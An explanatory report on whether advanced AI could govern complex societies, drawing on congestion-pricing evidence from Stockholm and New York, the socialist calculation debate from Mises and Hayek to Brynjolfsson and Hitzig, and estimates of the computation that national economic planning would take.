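# Could advanced AI govern complex societies? The evidence on social prediction and the dispute over exponential and sigmoid AI growth

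## What would it mean for an AI to govern, and why does the growth of AI matter to it?

Governments make binding decisions for large numbers of people, such as setting taxes, awarding contracts, and rationing road space and hospital beds. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help officials with parts of this work, and people have long asked whether machines could take over the rest. The answer depends partly on whether better reasoning is enough to run a society, and partly on how capable AI becomes. AI capability has risen fast for several years. If it keeps rising at the same percentage rate, systems far stronger than today's will arrive soon. If the rise is the lower half of an S-shaped curve, it will level off, perhaps before AI is capable enough to govern.

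Here, "AI governance" means governing by AI. The phrase more often refers to the laws, standards and company policies that people use to control AI.

### Five tasks

A congestion charge is a small example of what governing involves. A city bills drivers for entering its centre at busy hours, so that some will travel at another time, take another route or go by train. Stockholm tried a charge in 2006 and made it permanent in 2007. New York started one in January 2025 and now charges drivers $9 per car to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at peak hours. To run such a scheme, a government has to learn the state of the society, predict what a policy would do, decide between conflicting aims, carry out the decision, and correct errors.

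Learning the state of things takes more than counting, as New York's congestion toll shows. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a first-anniversary press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's transit and defends the toll in court, puts weekday speeds inside the zone 4 percent above those of 2024. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at 11 percent. It uses Google Maps data and a synthetic control, a method that estimates from places without a toll how fast New York's traffic would have moved without one. Both figures can be right if traffic would otherwise have slowed, because the gain over that estimate would then be larger than the gain over 2024. The findings on air quality are harder to reconcile. The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found 22 percent less fine-particle pollution in the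 zone, while Cook and colleagues found little effect. Asking drivers would not have settled much. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) analysed six surveys from 2004 to 2011 and concluded that the respondents themselves had not noticed about three quarters of the fall in car trips.

Stockholm's planners forecast the effects of congestion pricing with a transport model, a program that estimates which trips people will make and by what route. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's output with what happened. The model predicted traffic through the bottlenecks, public transport ridership, driving in the centre and possible effects on the ring roads well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions about the design. It also did considerably better than experts' unaided judgement. It missed the large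 fall in queuing times because it was a static model, which assigns a steady flow to each road and does not follow queues as they form and clear. In New York, the official environmental assessment forecast more trucks on the Cross Bronx Expressway, according to Streetsblog NYC's *How congestion pricing proved the haters wrong* (2026), but the MTA reports 4.3 percent fewer. A before-and-after count cannot prove that the toll caused this fall.

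A congestion charge can aim to clear the roads or raise money, and a forecast can't decide which matters more. The best toll for one aim may not suit the other, or the people who pay it. New York had planned to charge $15, but Governor Kathy Hochul paused the scheme in 2024. AP's *New York’s congestion toll into Manhattan upheld by a federal judge* (2026) reports that many saw the pause as a way to help suburban Democrats in close congressional races. Hochul brought the scheme back after the election at $9. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* concedes that $15 may have been closer to the best toll for traffic, but considers $9 closer to "governing reality". Choosing between the two tolls requires a value judgment about how much slower traffic is worth accepting to save a commuter $6.

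Carrying out the decision takes cameras, billing and the legal power to use them. In February 2025 the federal Department of Transportation withdrew its approval of New York's toll. A federal judge ruled in March 2026 that the department had no authority to withdraw it on its own. The government's appeal was still pending at the end of November, according to Streetsblog NYC's *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (2026).

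A single good forecast does not remove the need to correct errors. Stockholm allowed for correction by running its congestion charge for some months, switching it off, and letting residents vote on whether to bring it back. In *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017) reviewed ten years of results from Stockholm and Gothenburg. They found a lower price elasticity (the percentage change in traffic for each 1 percent change in price) when the cities raised their charges than when they introduced them. A planner who assumed that drivers would respond as they had the first time would have overestimated the effect of the increase. New York will face the same forecasting problem in 2028, when the peak toll for cars rises to $12, according to Land Line's *Did DOT flip on congestion pricing?*

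### Four degrees of involvement

An AI could take on much or little of this.

- As an **adviser**, it estimates what a $9 toll and a $15 toll would do, and elected people choose.
- As an **administrator with delegated powers**, it sets the toll itself, perhaps hour by hour, for purposes and within limits that a legislature has written down. A minister or a court can overrule it.
- As an **economic planner**, it decides how much road space, steel, fuel and labour goes to each use across a whole economy. Markets now do most of that work through prices, and economists have argued since 1920, in what they call the calculation debate, over whether any central body could do it instead.
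- As a **ruler**, it decides whether the city should have a charge at all and what the charge is for, and no human office stands above it.

In this report, "rule by AI" means any arrangement in which an AI system makes binding public decisions. This includes an AI administrator, planner or ruler, but not an adviser. An adviser needs to be good at learning and predicting, and people do the rest. An administrator also carries out decisions and corrects some of its own errors. Only a ruler has full control over the choice between conflicting aims, and better data helps less with that choice than with the other tasks.

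An AI's official title is a poor guide to how much it governs. In September 2025, Albania's parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot with the rank of minister and a brief to intervene in public procurement. A year later, the head of the country's procurement agency described the project as still in development, with the technical specifications barely written, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The government had named no person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that in November 2026 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand. Although Diella is formally a minister, the plan so far is for something closer to an administrator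 under audit.

### Exponential growth and the sigmoid

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Its doubling time then stays the same, however large it gets. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual example is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space:

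y = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here y is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate. The inflection point, t0, is when the absolute gain per unit of time peaks, which on a logistic curve happens when y is half of L. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the formula reduces to roughly L × exp(r(t − t0)), which is exponential growth.

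The table compares the two, with a ceiling of 100, an inflection point at year 6, and r chosen so that the exponential doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential | Sigmoid | Sigmoid's gain over the previous two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 8 | 400 | 80 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,600 | 94.1 | 14.1 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 98.5 | 4.3 |

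At year 2 the sigmoid is only 6 percent below the exponential. By year 6 it is half the exponential, and by year 12 the exponential is 65 times as high as the sigmoid. The sigmoid's percentage growth rate, r(1 − y/L), falls from the start, but its absolute gain, r × y × (1 − y/L), keeps increasing until the inflection point. Two people can therefore disagree about whether progress is slowing in year 4 because one is looking at the growth rate and the other at the absolute gain.

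Applying these curves to AI requires a measure of capability, which has no natural unit. One widely used measure is the time horizon from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. Growth can also follow other curves, including ones faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

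For governing, the level at which AI capability levels off matters as much as whether it does. Suppose running a city's transport well takes a capability of 60 on the table's scale. The sigmoid reaches 60 before year 7, less than a year and a half after the exponential, and its later levelling off near 100 makes no difference to the city. If the job takes 150, the sigmoid never gets there. A sceptic who relies on the sigmoid therefore has to argue that AI progress will level off below what the job demands, which requires some idea of what it demands.

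### Four claims in a chain

The case that growing AI will end up able to govern rests on four claims:

1. Capability keeps rising as developers put more computation, data and research into AI.
2. The resources for this, such as chips, electricity and money, can be had.
3. Social systems yield to better reasoning: a capable enough system, working from data that someone can actually collect, will predict and steer a society better than people do.
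4. Reasoning is what governing lacks, so that more of it would mend what now goes wrong.

The case depends on all four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Even a steep growth curve is evidence only about capability and resources, not about whether societies are predictable or what their governments lack.

AI progress could level off, forming a sigmoid on a chart, for two different reasons. Extra computation might stop improving capability, so that companies build and power new data centres but each new system forecasts traffic no better than the last. Or every tenfold increase in computation might still bring an improvement, but nobody can power or pay for the next one. The remedy would be new ideas in the first case and new power stations in the second.

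Even an extremely capable AI might not have been able to predict how opinion on Stockholm's congestion charge would change. About two thirds of residents opposed the charge before the trial, but around 70 percent supported it by 2011. Economists' standard account, in which people favour a charge if they expect to gain from it, cannot in its simplest form explain such a swing. Eliasson found that self-interest and beliefs about the charge's effects explained much of who supported or opposed it at any given moment, but only a minor part of the change over time. Opinion also became more favourable after charges were introduced in Norway and London, so a well-read forecaster might have guessed the direction of the change, though not necessarily its size. Perhaps a better reasoner could have worked out the size from the surveys of 2004 and 2005. But if people had yet to form the attitudes in question,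 the surveys may not have contained the necessary information, and then no amount of reasoning would have found it.

Finally, even if societies were highly predictable, better reasoning might still not be what governments lack. Transport planners and economists had recommended congestion pricing for decades before Stockholm adopted it, but public opposition stood in the way. Political bargaining removed that obstacle, rather than a better model. The small Green party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic mayor had publicly promised voters that there would be no such charge. New York's toll had forecasts and a state law behind it, but still spent its first two years in court over who had the power to stop it.

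Finding a policy that people will accept is itself a reasoning problem, however, and a capable adviser might solve it. Stockholm held its referendum after the trial, when residents had experienced emptier streets, and 53 percent voted to keep the charge. Eliasson judges that this order of events was crucial. An AI adviser that knew how opinion had moved elsewhere could have helped by recommending the same order on purpose. But an adviser still needs a party or a mayor willing to act on its advice. An AI ruler that needed neither would have been imposing the charge on a city where two in three residents did not want it.

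## Can the knowledge needed to run an economy be gathered in one place?

Officials who set a congestion toll price one good, road space, and can look up the price of nearly everything that affects it, such as fuel, wages and train fares. A planner in charge of a whole economy would have no such prices unless it produced them itself. The calculation debate, which began in Vienna after the First World War, is about whether it could. *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the economist Lynne Kiesling's blog Knowledge Problem, recounts the debate's origins. Otto Neurath, a Viennese economist, argued that the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that money might even become unnecessary. His colleague Ludwig von Mises disagreed.

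### Mises and Lange on prices

Mises (1920) accepted in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that some exchange would survive under socialism. Citizens would receive coupons for consumer goods and could trade what they got. If one cigar traded for five cigarettes, officials would learn how people valued the two. But the community would own all the machines, mines and land, and nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no money price. A state choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine could list the steel, cement and labour that each project needs, but it would have no common unit in which to add them up. A lone farmer choosing between hunting and grazing can manage without a common unit, because both processes are short and he can see what each requires. In an industrial economy the chains of production are too long for that.

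Mises also saw that prices leave out whatever people do not trade. If a waterworks would spoil a waterfall, its accounts show the loss only to the extent that fewer tourists come. He thought people could weigh such things without a price. Many government decisions involve goods like the waterfall, so his argument is much stronger against an AI planner than against an AI administrator that sets a toll.

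In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could supply the missing prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for every machine and material, and the managers of state firms take those prices as given when deciding how to produce. The board then raises the price of goods that run short and lowers the price of goods that pile up. A congestion toll works this way on a small scale, since a public body sets a price for road space, counts the cars and can change the price later. Lange's board would have to do the same for every good at once, while tastes, techniques and supplies kept changing.

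Lange later thought that an electronic computer could solve the equations outright. But someone would still have to supply the numbers, and the most influential argument against planning is about those numbers.

### Three claims about knowledge

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a planner who knew everyone's preferences and all the available means would face only a problem of logic. He thought such a planner would give each resource a numerical index, much like a price. He objected that nobody has this data or ever could. People often merge three different claims into this objection, and AI does not affect them equally.

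One claim is that knowledge is dispersed. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Market prices let other people benefit from such facts without collecting them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin without knowing why. Gogoll (2026) notes in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that a central planner who could collect all these facts would also have to react before they changed.

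Another claim is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute's essay *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of riding a bicycle, which has little to do with knowing the physics of balance. But dispersed knowledge need not be tacit. Someone who knows that a half-empty steamer leaves on Tuesday, for example, can enter that in a database.

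The last claim is that some knowledge does not exist until competition produces it. For example, nobody knows whether customers will pay for a new kind of product until a firm tries to sell it, so a planner could not find the answer even with access to every record and every mind.

Hayek wrote that knowledge of time and place "cannot enter into statistics" because statisticians lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision at hand. The quoted phrase sounds like a claim about tacit knowledge, but this reason is narrower. A modern retailer's database can keep a separate record for each product in each shop, so this loss of detail is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 1945.

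### A headquarters and two cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned Hayek's argument into a mathematical model to see what AI would change. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each of the three can make an effort that no contract specifies, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three then divide the proceeds according to what each would add to every team that could form. Owning a café improves a party's bargaining position, which gives it more reason to make the effort. The model compares the total value when headquarters owns both cafés with the total when each manager owns her own.

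The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of just one. The autonomy parameter, α, is the value of a manager's extra effort when she works alone, as a share (from 0 to 1) of its value when she works with headquarters.

The Shapley value divides the proceeds by giving each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, the manager joins before headquarters and has only what she owns. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last, and her effort is then worth the same whoever owns the cafés.

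Suppose an extra hour of her effort is worth $60 when she works with headquarters and her own café, and α is 0.2.

- If she owns her café, the one order with headquarters gives her a sixth of $60, which is $10. On her own the hour is worth $12, and the three orders in which she arrives before headquarters give her half of that, $6. The total is $16.
- If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nothing to fall back on. But the $60 becomes $60 × λ, because headquarters can now direct both cafés together, and a sixth of that is $10 × λ.

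Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ is above 1.6. The paper's Proposition 1 gives the general condition as λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so when this condition holds, both it and the managers have stronger incentives under central ownership, which then yields more in total. Central ownership can also yield more below the threshold if headquarters' own effort matters enough.

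Proposition 2 adds Hayek's assumption that each café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. When headquarters works with one manager, the other café now adds nothing because its own manager is absent, so the multiplier drops out. The manager gets $10 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way, so local ownership yields more however large λ is.

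Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make that assumption false. AI systems already digitise old records, learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work, and find patterns in card fraud that no person could list. Once headquarters can copy what the manager knows, it can run the second café without her, and Proposition 1 applies again. Copying her knowledge reverses the result only if coordination matters enough. With α at 0.2 and λ at 1.3, the manager still has more reason to work when she owns the café, and the outcome depends on how much headquarters' effort is worth. Headquarters can also send codified knowledge to local managers, who can then do what only headquarters could do before.

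A version with many cafés also limits the number of cafés that headquarters can track. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, central ownership is sure to win only if λ exceeds about 12 when headquarters can track 10 cafés, or about 1.2 when it can track all 100. AI that reads more data at once lowers the threshold even if it codifies nothing new.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that knowledge becomes transferable and work out what follows. They also assume that λ is never below 1, which means that central direction can never make local effort less valuable in their model. They do not estimate λ or α for any industry, so their work does not show which industries are past the threshold.

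### Evidence from firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of the American market has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, more in sales than in staff.

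Mrs. Fields and Walmart moved decisions from the branch to the centre. The market shares are weaker evidence of this, because a firm can buy its rivals and leave their managers in charge. Most of these changes also came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict what more powerful systems will do.

A bigger problem with using firms as evidence in the calculation debate is that they plan inside a market. Walmart can see what suppliers and rivals charge and what a warehouse costs to rent, and it can judge its plans by its profit. If it owned every supplier and every competitor, it would run into Mises's problem. Successful planning inside large firms is therefore poor evidence that a planner could do without markets.

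Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that could keep decisions local:

- People still cope better than machines with rare situations and can learn from a handful of examples. Some tastes may be too individual for any model to learn perfectly.
- Signals take time to travel, so a machine that must react within milliseconds cannot wait for a distant controller.
- Contracts between AI systems would also leave gaps, and separate systems might need their own authority to deal with surprises.
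- Competition law, privacy law and professional licensing can all stop decisions from moving to the centre. People may also simply want a human judge or pilot.

They expect the technical limits to apply to less of the economy as AI improves, though the decline may not be steady, because local judgement is especially valuable in turbulent periods. The legal limits depend on what voters and legislators want.

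### How much tacit knowledge can a machine learn?

The Cosmos Institute's essay responds to optimists, including Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. In its hypothetical example, a bank manager meets a local business owner about extending his loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and the difference from earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues as separate data points.

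The essay concedes that a model trained on video and audio might pick up the same cues. It also concedes that self-driving cars have proved Polanyi wrong about one of his examples, the claim that no schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace a driver's skill. But it argues that interpreting people is different in kind from steering a car, and that someone has to decide what to record. If the bank keeps the transcript and the financial figures but not the handshake, the model can't learn from the handshake.

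I would not put much weight on the difference in kind. A bank mainly needs to know who will repay, and a model could predict that better than the manager does without perceiving the meeting as she does. Cosmos Institute offers no comparison of default rates. Its remark that AI falters in complicated social games is about the systems of its day and could be outdated by the next one. The point about recording is sounder, but the limit it describes can change, because a bank that finds its files too thin can record more.

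Engineers building self-driving cars did not need drivers to explain their skill, because they had a great many examples of driving and a way to tell good driving from bad. This suggests that people's inability to put tacit knowledge into words remains a barrier only where examples are rare or people don't agree on what a good outcome would be.

### Incentives to misreport

People may not tell a planner what they know, even when they could easily write it down, because they may gain by keeping it to themselves. *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2020) illustrates this with the teaching timetable of the author's economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. About 32 staff state which courses they would like to teach and when. Finding the best timetable from those requests takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet, so computing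 power is not the difficulty.

The requests, however, are not honest. Fernández-Villaverde might not much mind teaching a large new course on a fashionable subject, and the students would benefit. But he would get no extra pay for the extra work, so he asks for a small class on an old topic. The department could instead ask everyone to name a price for each course and assign the courses accordingly, much as Lange and Lerner's market socialism would. Then a professor who believes his colleagues hate large courses will ask for more than he would accept. He may even spend years pretending to dislike large courses to push up the price. And once he has the course, the department cannot easily observe how much effort he puts into it.

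He accepts that a clever set of rules might get honest answers from one department, but doubts it would work for anything much more complex. In his view, markets remain the only reliable method, because they reward people for acting on what they know. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to a rival. That protection depends on competition, so a dominant firm can hold out for a high price even in a market.

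An AI planner might try to get around the problem by watching people instead of asking them. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, point out that smartphone data already give a fairly clear picture of what the phones' owners do and like. But people can also fake what they do. Some drivers put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. Gmeiner and Harper expect similar deception from factory managers and local officials, who might distort data to attract resources or keep more workers than they need. They expect the most deception from entrepreneurs, because in a fully planned economy deceiving the planner would be the main way left to profit.

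Governments already face a milder form of this problem. Tax offices depend on returns from people who gain by understating their income, and they catch some cheating through audits. An AI administrator could probably do the same, and might be better at spotting false returns. A planner is in a worse position, because false data about one material would distort its plans for everything made from that material.

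### Knowledge that competition produces

Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched the Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of his company. Sony's market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because its existence helped create the demand for it.

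Morita did have evidence, because he had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. It took skill to interpret, but an AI might manage it too. He was also at the top of the firm and overruled the people below him, so the story does not show local knowledge defeating headquarters. His advantage was that he could risk Sony's money on a guess without first persuading a national planner, and customers were free to prove him wrong.

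AI looks stronger against a related argument from the economist Israel Kirzner, retold in the same essay. A mother pays a travelling salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only a clear container full of marbles, which she could have made in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She already had all the facts she needed but had not noticed the opportunity. Kirzner regarded alertness to such opportunities as the core of entrepreneurship. But computers can search known facts for combinations that people have overlooked, and Gmeiner and Harper accept that AI could spot some profit opportunities in this way.

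Steven Phelan, whom Kiesling quotes on Knowledge Problem, objects that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it does not care which outcome occurs, so people have to tell it what to value. That objection seems weak against an AI told to make a profit, since many human managers work on the same terms. The harder problem is that even an excellent guess about a new product is still a guess until customers can choose whether to buy it.

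Markets run many of these tests, and a lot of them fail. Gmeiner and Harper cite a failure rate of around 40 percent for new consumer products, and only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 lasted five years. In their account, markets also waste resources, but they beat central planning because they correct the waste quickly, as firms that make no profit close. A planner could run experiments too, but a system that enforces a complete plan would tend to treat an unplanned business as an error to correct. It could leave room for new firms, as China did when it let businesses sell on a free market once they had met their state targets, but to that extent it would no longer be planning the whole economy.

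Better AI therefore weakens the claim that knowledge is too dispersed to collect, except for knowledge people have reason to hide. It also weakens the claim about tacit knowledge wherever there are plenty of recorded examples and a clear measure of success. It does little to weaken the claim about competition. AI could improve the guesses and reduce the number of failures, to a degree that depends on how predictable people are, but somebody would still have to try things out. AI systems could do that themselves as rival firms with their own budgets and the possibility of going bankrupt, but that would be a market run by AI rather than an AI planner.

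### Goals and power

A planner with perfect information would still need to know what the economy is for. Gmeiner and Harper think so even though they concede that AI seriously undermines the arguments of Mises and Hayek. They give the example of a drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and extends a dying patient's life by two or three months. A planner told to preserve life will pay for it, while one told to get the most health from its budget will spend the money on patients with better prospects. In a market, prices help decide such cases, which Gmeiner and Harper consider an advantage. But prices favour people who have money, which is one reason many countries do not leave cancer treatment to the market. Somebody has to choose the goal under either system, and with an AI planner much of that choice would fall to the programmers who write the goal into the software.

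The economist Daron Acemoglu raised a different objection in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. He called "AI socialism", the hope that AI will let planners find the best allocation, only a superficial critique of Hayek, partly for the familiar reason that markets create information as well as process it. But he added that even if an AI could do everything a market does, giving its power to a central authority would be dangerous. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation, and a better planning system would have helped him take the grain.

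This objection would hold even if AI solved every problem of knowledge, and it also applies to private companies. Acemoglu warned that a few large firms were leading the development of AI and that much of humanity might get its information from the same model. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig share the worry that concentrated economic power turns into political power. Acemoglu thinks that keeping markets decentralised in an age of AI may require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually seen as a threat to decentralised markets.

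## With all the facts in hand, could a computer work out the plan?

Suppose every manager told the truth, one database listed every machine, mine and production method, and nothing changed while the planner worked. Hayek granted that such a planner would face only a problem of logic. That problem could still take longer to solve than the planner has, depending on what kind of problem it is.

### Goods, recipes and limits

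In the 1930s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to write a production plan as what is now called a linear programme. It lists the goods, the recipes for making them, the limits on resources, and an objective, which is a number to make as large as possible. "Linear" means that making twice as much of a good takes twice as much of every input.

Take a workshop that makes coats and blankets. A coat needs 2 metres of cloth and 3 hours of labour, and a blanket needs 4 metres and 1 hour. The workshop has 200 metres and 150 hours, and its planner values a coat at 4 points and a blanket at 3. With c coats and b blankets, the problem is:

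maximise 4c + 3b, subject to 2c + 4b ≤ 200 and 3c + b ≤ 150

The best plan is 40 coats and 30 blankets, which scores 250. Making only coats would score 200, and making only blankets 150.

The solution also gives a value for each resource. Another metre of cloth would raise the best score by half a point, and another hour of labour by one point. Economists call these values shadow prices. They give the planner the common unit that Mises said it would lack, but only because somebody has already decided what coats and blankets are worth.

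### A thousand years or seventeen minutes

The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how much computation a national plan of this kind would take. It starts from a count of 12 million distinct products in the Soviet Union of 1983, down to types of ball bearing. Commercial software could already solve a linear programme of that size in a few minutes on a desktop computer. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With a thousand locations, 12 million goods become 12 billion.

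The best general methods come with a guarantee that the number of steps grows no faster than

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of goods, m is the number of limits and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the cost rises as n^3.5, and a thousand times as many goods take about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi generously cut the few minutes to one second and still got about a thousand years for a single plan. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because the error enters only through a logarithm. Computing just the prices and letting firms respond to them saves nothing either, since nobody knows a way to find the best prices that is easier than finding the plan.

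Two decades earlier, the economist Cottrell and the computer scientist Cockshott had reached the opposite conclusion in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993). They started with a fixed list of final goods and asked how much of everything an economy must produce to deliver it. The calculation is complicated because making steel takes electricity and making electricity takes steel. If x is the total output of each good, A is the table of inputs per unit of output and d is the list of final goods, then x = Ax + d.

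The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n products. For 10 million products, they estimated that it would take 1.5 million years on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s. Guessing the outputs and correcting the guess about 20 times cuts that to 3 years. The table is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero, since a product might have 100 direct inputs rather than 10 million. A program that also skips the zeros finishes in 17 minutes. In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*, Samothrakis (2020) solved such systems for up to 50,000 industrial and 5,000 final goods in under 20 seconds on a desktop processor, using invented data.

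Paul Cockshott had independently made a similar case in 1990, claiming in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* that the time needed to balance a plan grows only slightly faster than the size of the economy. Shalizi, in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), accepted the arithmetic but replied that Cockshott's method solves an easier problem. The method adds up what a plan requires once somebody has chosen how much of each good to make and which recipe to use. In the workshop, it could show that 40 coats and 30 blankets need 200 metres of cloth and 150 hours, but not that this is the best mix to make.

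That objection also applies to the 17-minute figure, but Cottrell and Cockshott partly answer it. They would adjust the list of consumer goods according to what shoppers choose, and compare recipes by the hours of labour each one takes. If each round of adding up takes minutes, planners can run many rounds. Still, choosing the recipe that takes the least labour does not solve the linear programme, which accounts for every scarce resource at once.

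### The same sums on a 2026 machine

The largest scientific supercomputers now perform roughly 10^18 operations a second. The table assumes that a planner has sole use of one and can keep every processor busy.

| Calculation | Number of goods | Original estimate | At 10^18 operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up inputs, textbook method | 10 million | 1.5 million years | 3 hours |
| Adding up inputs, sparse method | 10 million | 17 minutes | far less than a second |
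| Finding the best plan, scaled up from real software | 12 billion | 1,000 years | about a week |
| Finding the best plan, worst-case formula | 12 billion | – | 17 billion years |

The top two lines keep Cottrell and Cockshott's assumption of ten computer instructions per calculation. The one-week figure rests on a guess that a 2012 desktop performed 10^11 operations a second and took three minutes to plan for 12 million goods. Shalizi's one-second starting point implies a machine about 180 times as fast as that desktop, and today's supercomputer is about 50,000 times as fast as Shalizi's machine.

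The figure of 17 billion years comes from putting 12 billion goods, and as many limits, into the formula and ignoring the logarithm. The formula applies to the hardest possible linear programme, and real ones can be far easier. For 12 million goods, it gives about a trillion times as many steps as the software of 2012 could have performed in three minutes. Most goods in an economy are made from only a few of the others, so the estimate of a week is probably more realistic.

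The one-week estimate is also optimistic about how much time planners could save by splitting the work. Shalizi points out that dividing a linear programme among many processors saves much time only if the problem has a special structure, and he sees no reason to expect that structure in an economy. Every industry competes for the same workers, for example, so no part of the plan is independent of the rest. Planners could ignore some of these links and let each processor plan its own part, but each processor would then act much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would resemble those of a market.

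### What more computing buys

A thousandfold increase in computing power can transform one planning problem and barely affect another.

| Steps grow as | A thousandfold more computing handles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times as many goods | adding up inputs from a sparse table |
| n³ | 10 times as many goods | adding up inputs by the textbook method |
| n^3.5 | 7 times as many goods | the worst-case linear programme |
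| 2ⁿ | about 10 more projects | checking every combination of projects |

If computing power doubled every year, a planner who needs about n³ steps to plan n goods could handle twice as many goods every three years. A planner who needs about 2ⁿ steps to choose among n projects could add only one project a year, so exponential growth in computing would produce only linear growth in the number of projects. A levelling-off in computing would therefore matter little for problems that existing machines already solve, and no plausible boom would make it practical to check every combination of a large number of projects.

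Linear programmes are among the easier problems to solve, as are other convex problems, in which any blend of two workable plans is also workable. Diminishing returns fit this description. For example, each extra bag of fertiliser raises a field's wheat yield by less than the last.

Indivisible projects do not fit it, because averaging two plans may call for half a bridge. Economies of scale cause the same trouble. Shalizi's example is a regular flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which needs fuel, pilots and a runway however few people are on board. Nobody knows a general method that solves every such problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Markets have difficulties here too, since high fixed costs tend to produce monopolies.

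Finding an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand for every good, is tractable when people's tastes are simple enough, for example if everybody will swap one good for another at a fixed rate. For more general tastes, computer scientists have shown that it belongs to a class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case. This is a difficulty for markets as well as planners, because a market also has to find those prices. Shalizi cites work by Robert Axtell showing that people trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium in time that grows roughly as n², faster than any known central method. But which equilibrium they reach depends on who trades with whom first.

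Some economists of Mises's school suspect that no algorithm could solve the planner's problem, however long it ran. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) leaves that claim to future research.

### Good answers to hard problems

These hardness results concern the worst case and usually the exact optimum. A government may not face the worst case, and a nearly optimal plan may be good enough. Suppose a city has a fixed budget and 1,000 possible road repairs. There are 2^1000 combinations, too many for any computer to check. But the city can rank the repairs by benefit per dollar and fund them from the top until the next one no longer fits. The total benefit then falls short of the best possible by at most the benefit of that next repair. If the repairs cost about the same and the budget covers 300 of them, the loss is at most about a third of one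 percent.

The shortcut fails when projects depend on each other, as a bridge depends on the road leading to it. Solvers can then treat the yes-or-no choices as fractions, which turns the problem back into a linear programme and gives a ceiling on how good any plan could be. If the best plan found so far is within 2 percent of that ceiling, the planner can stop. For some problems, though, even a decent approximation is hard to find.

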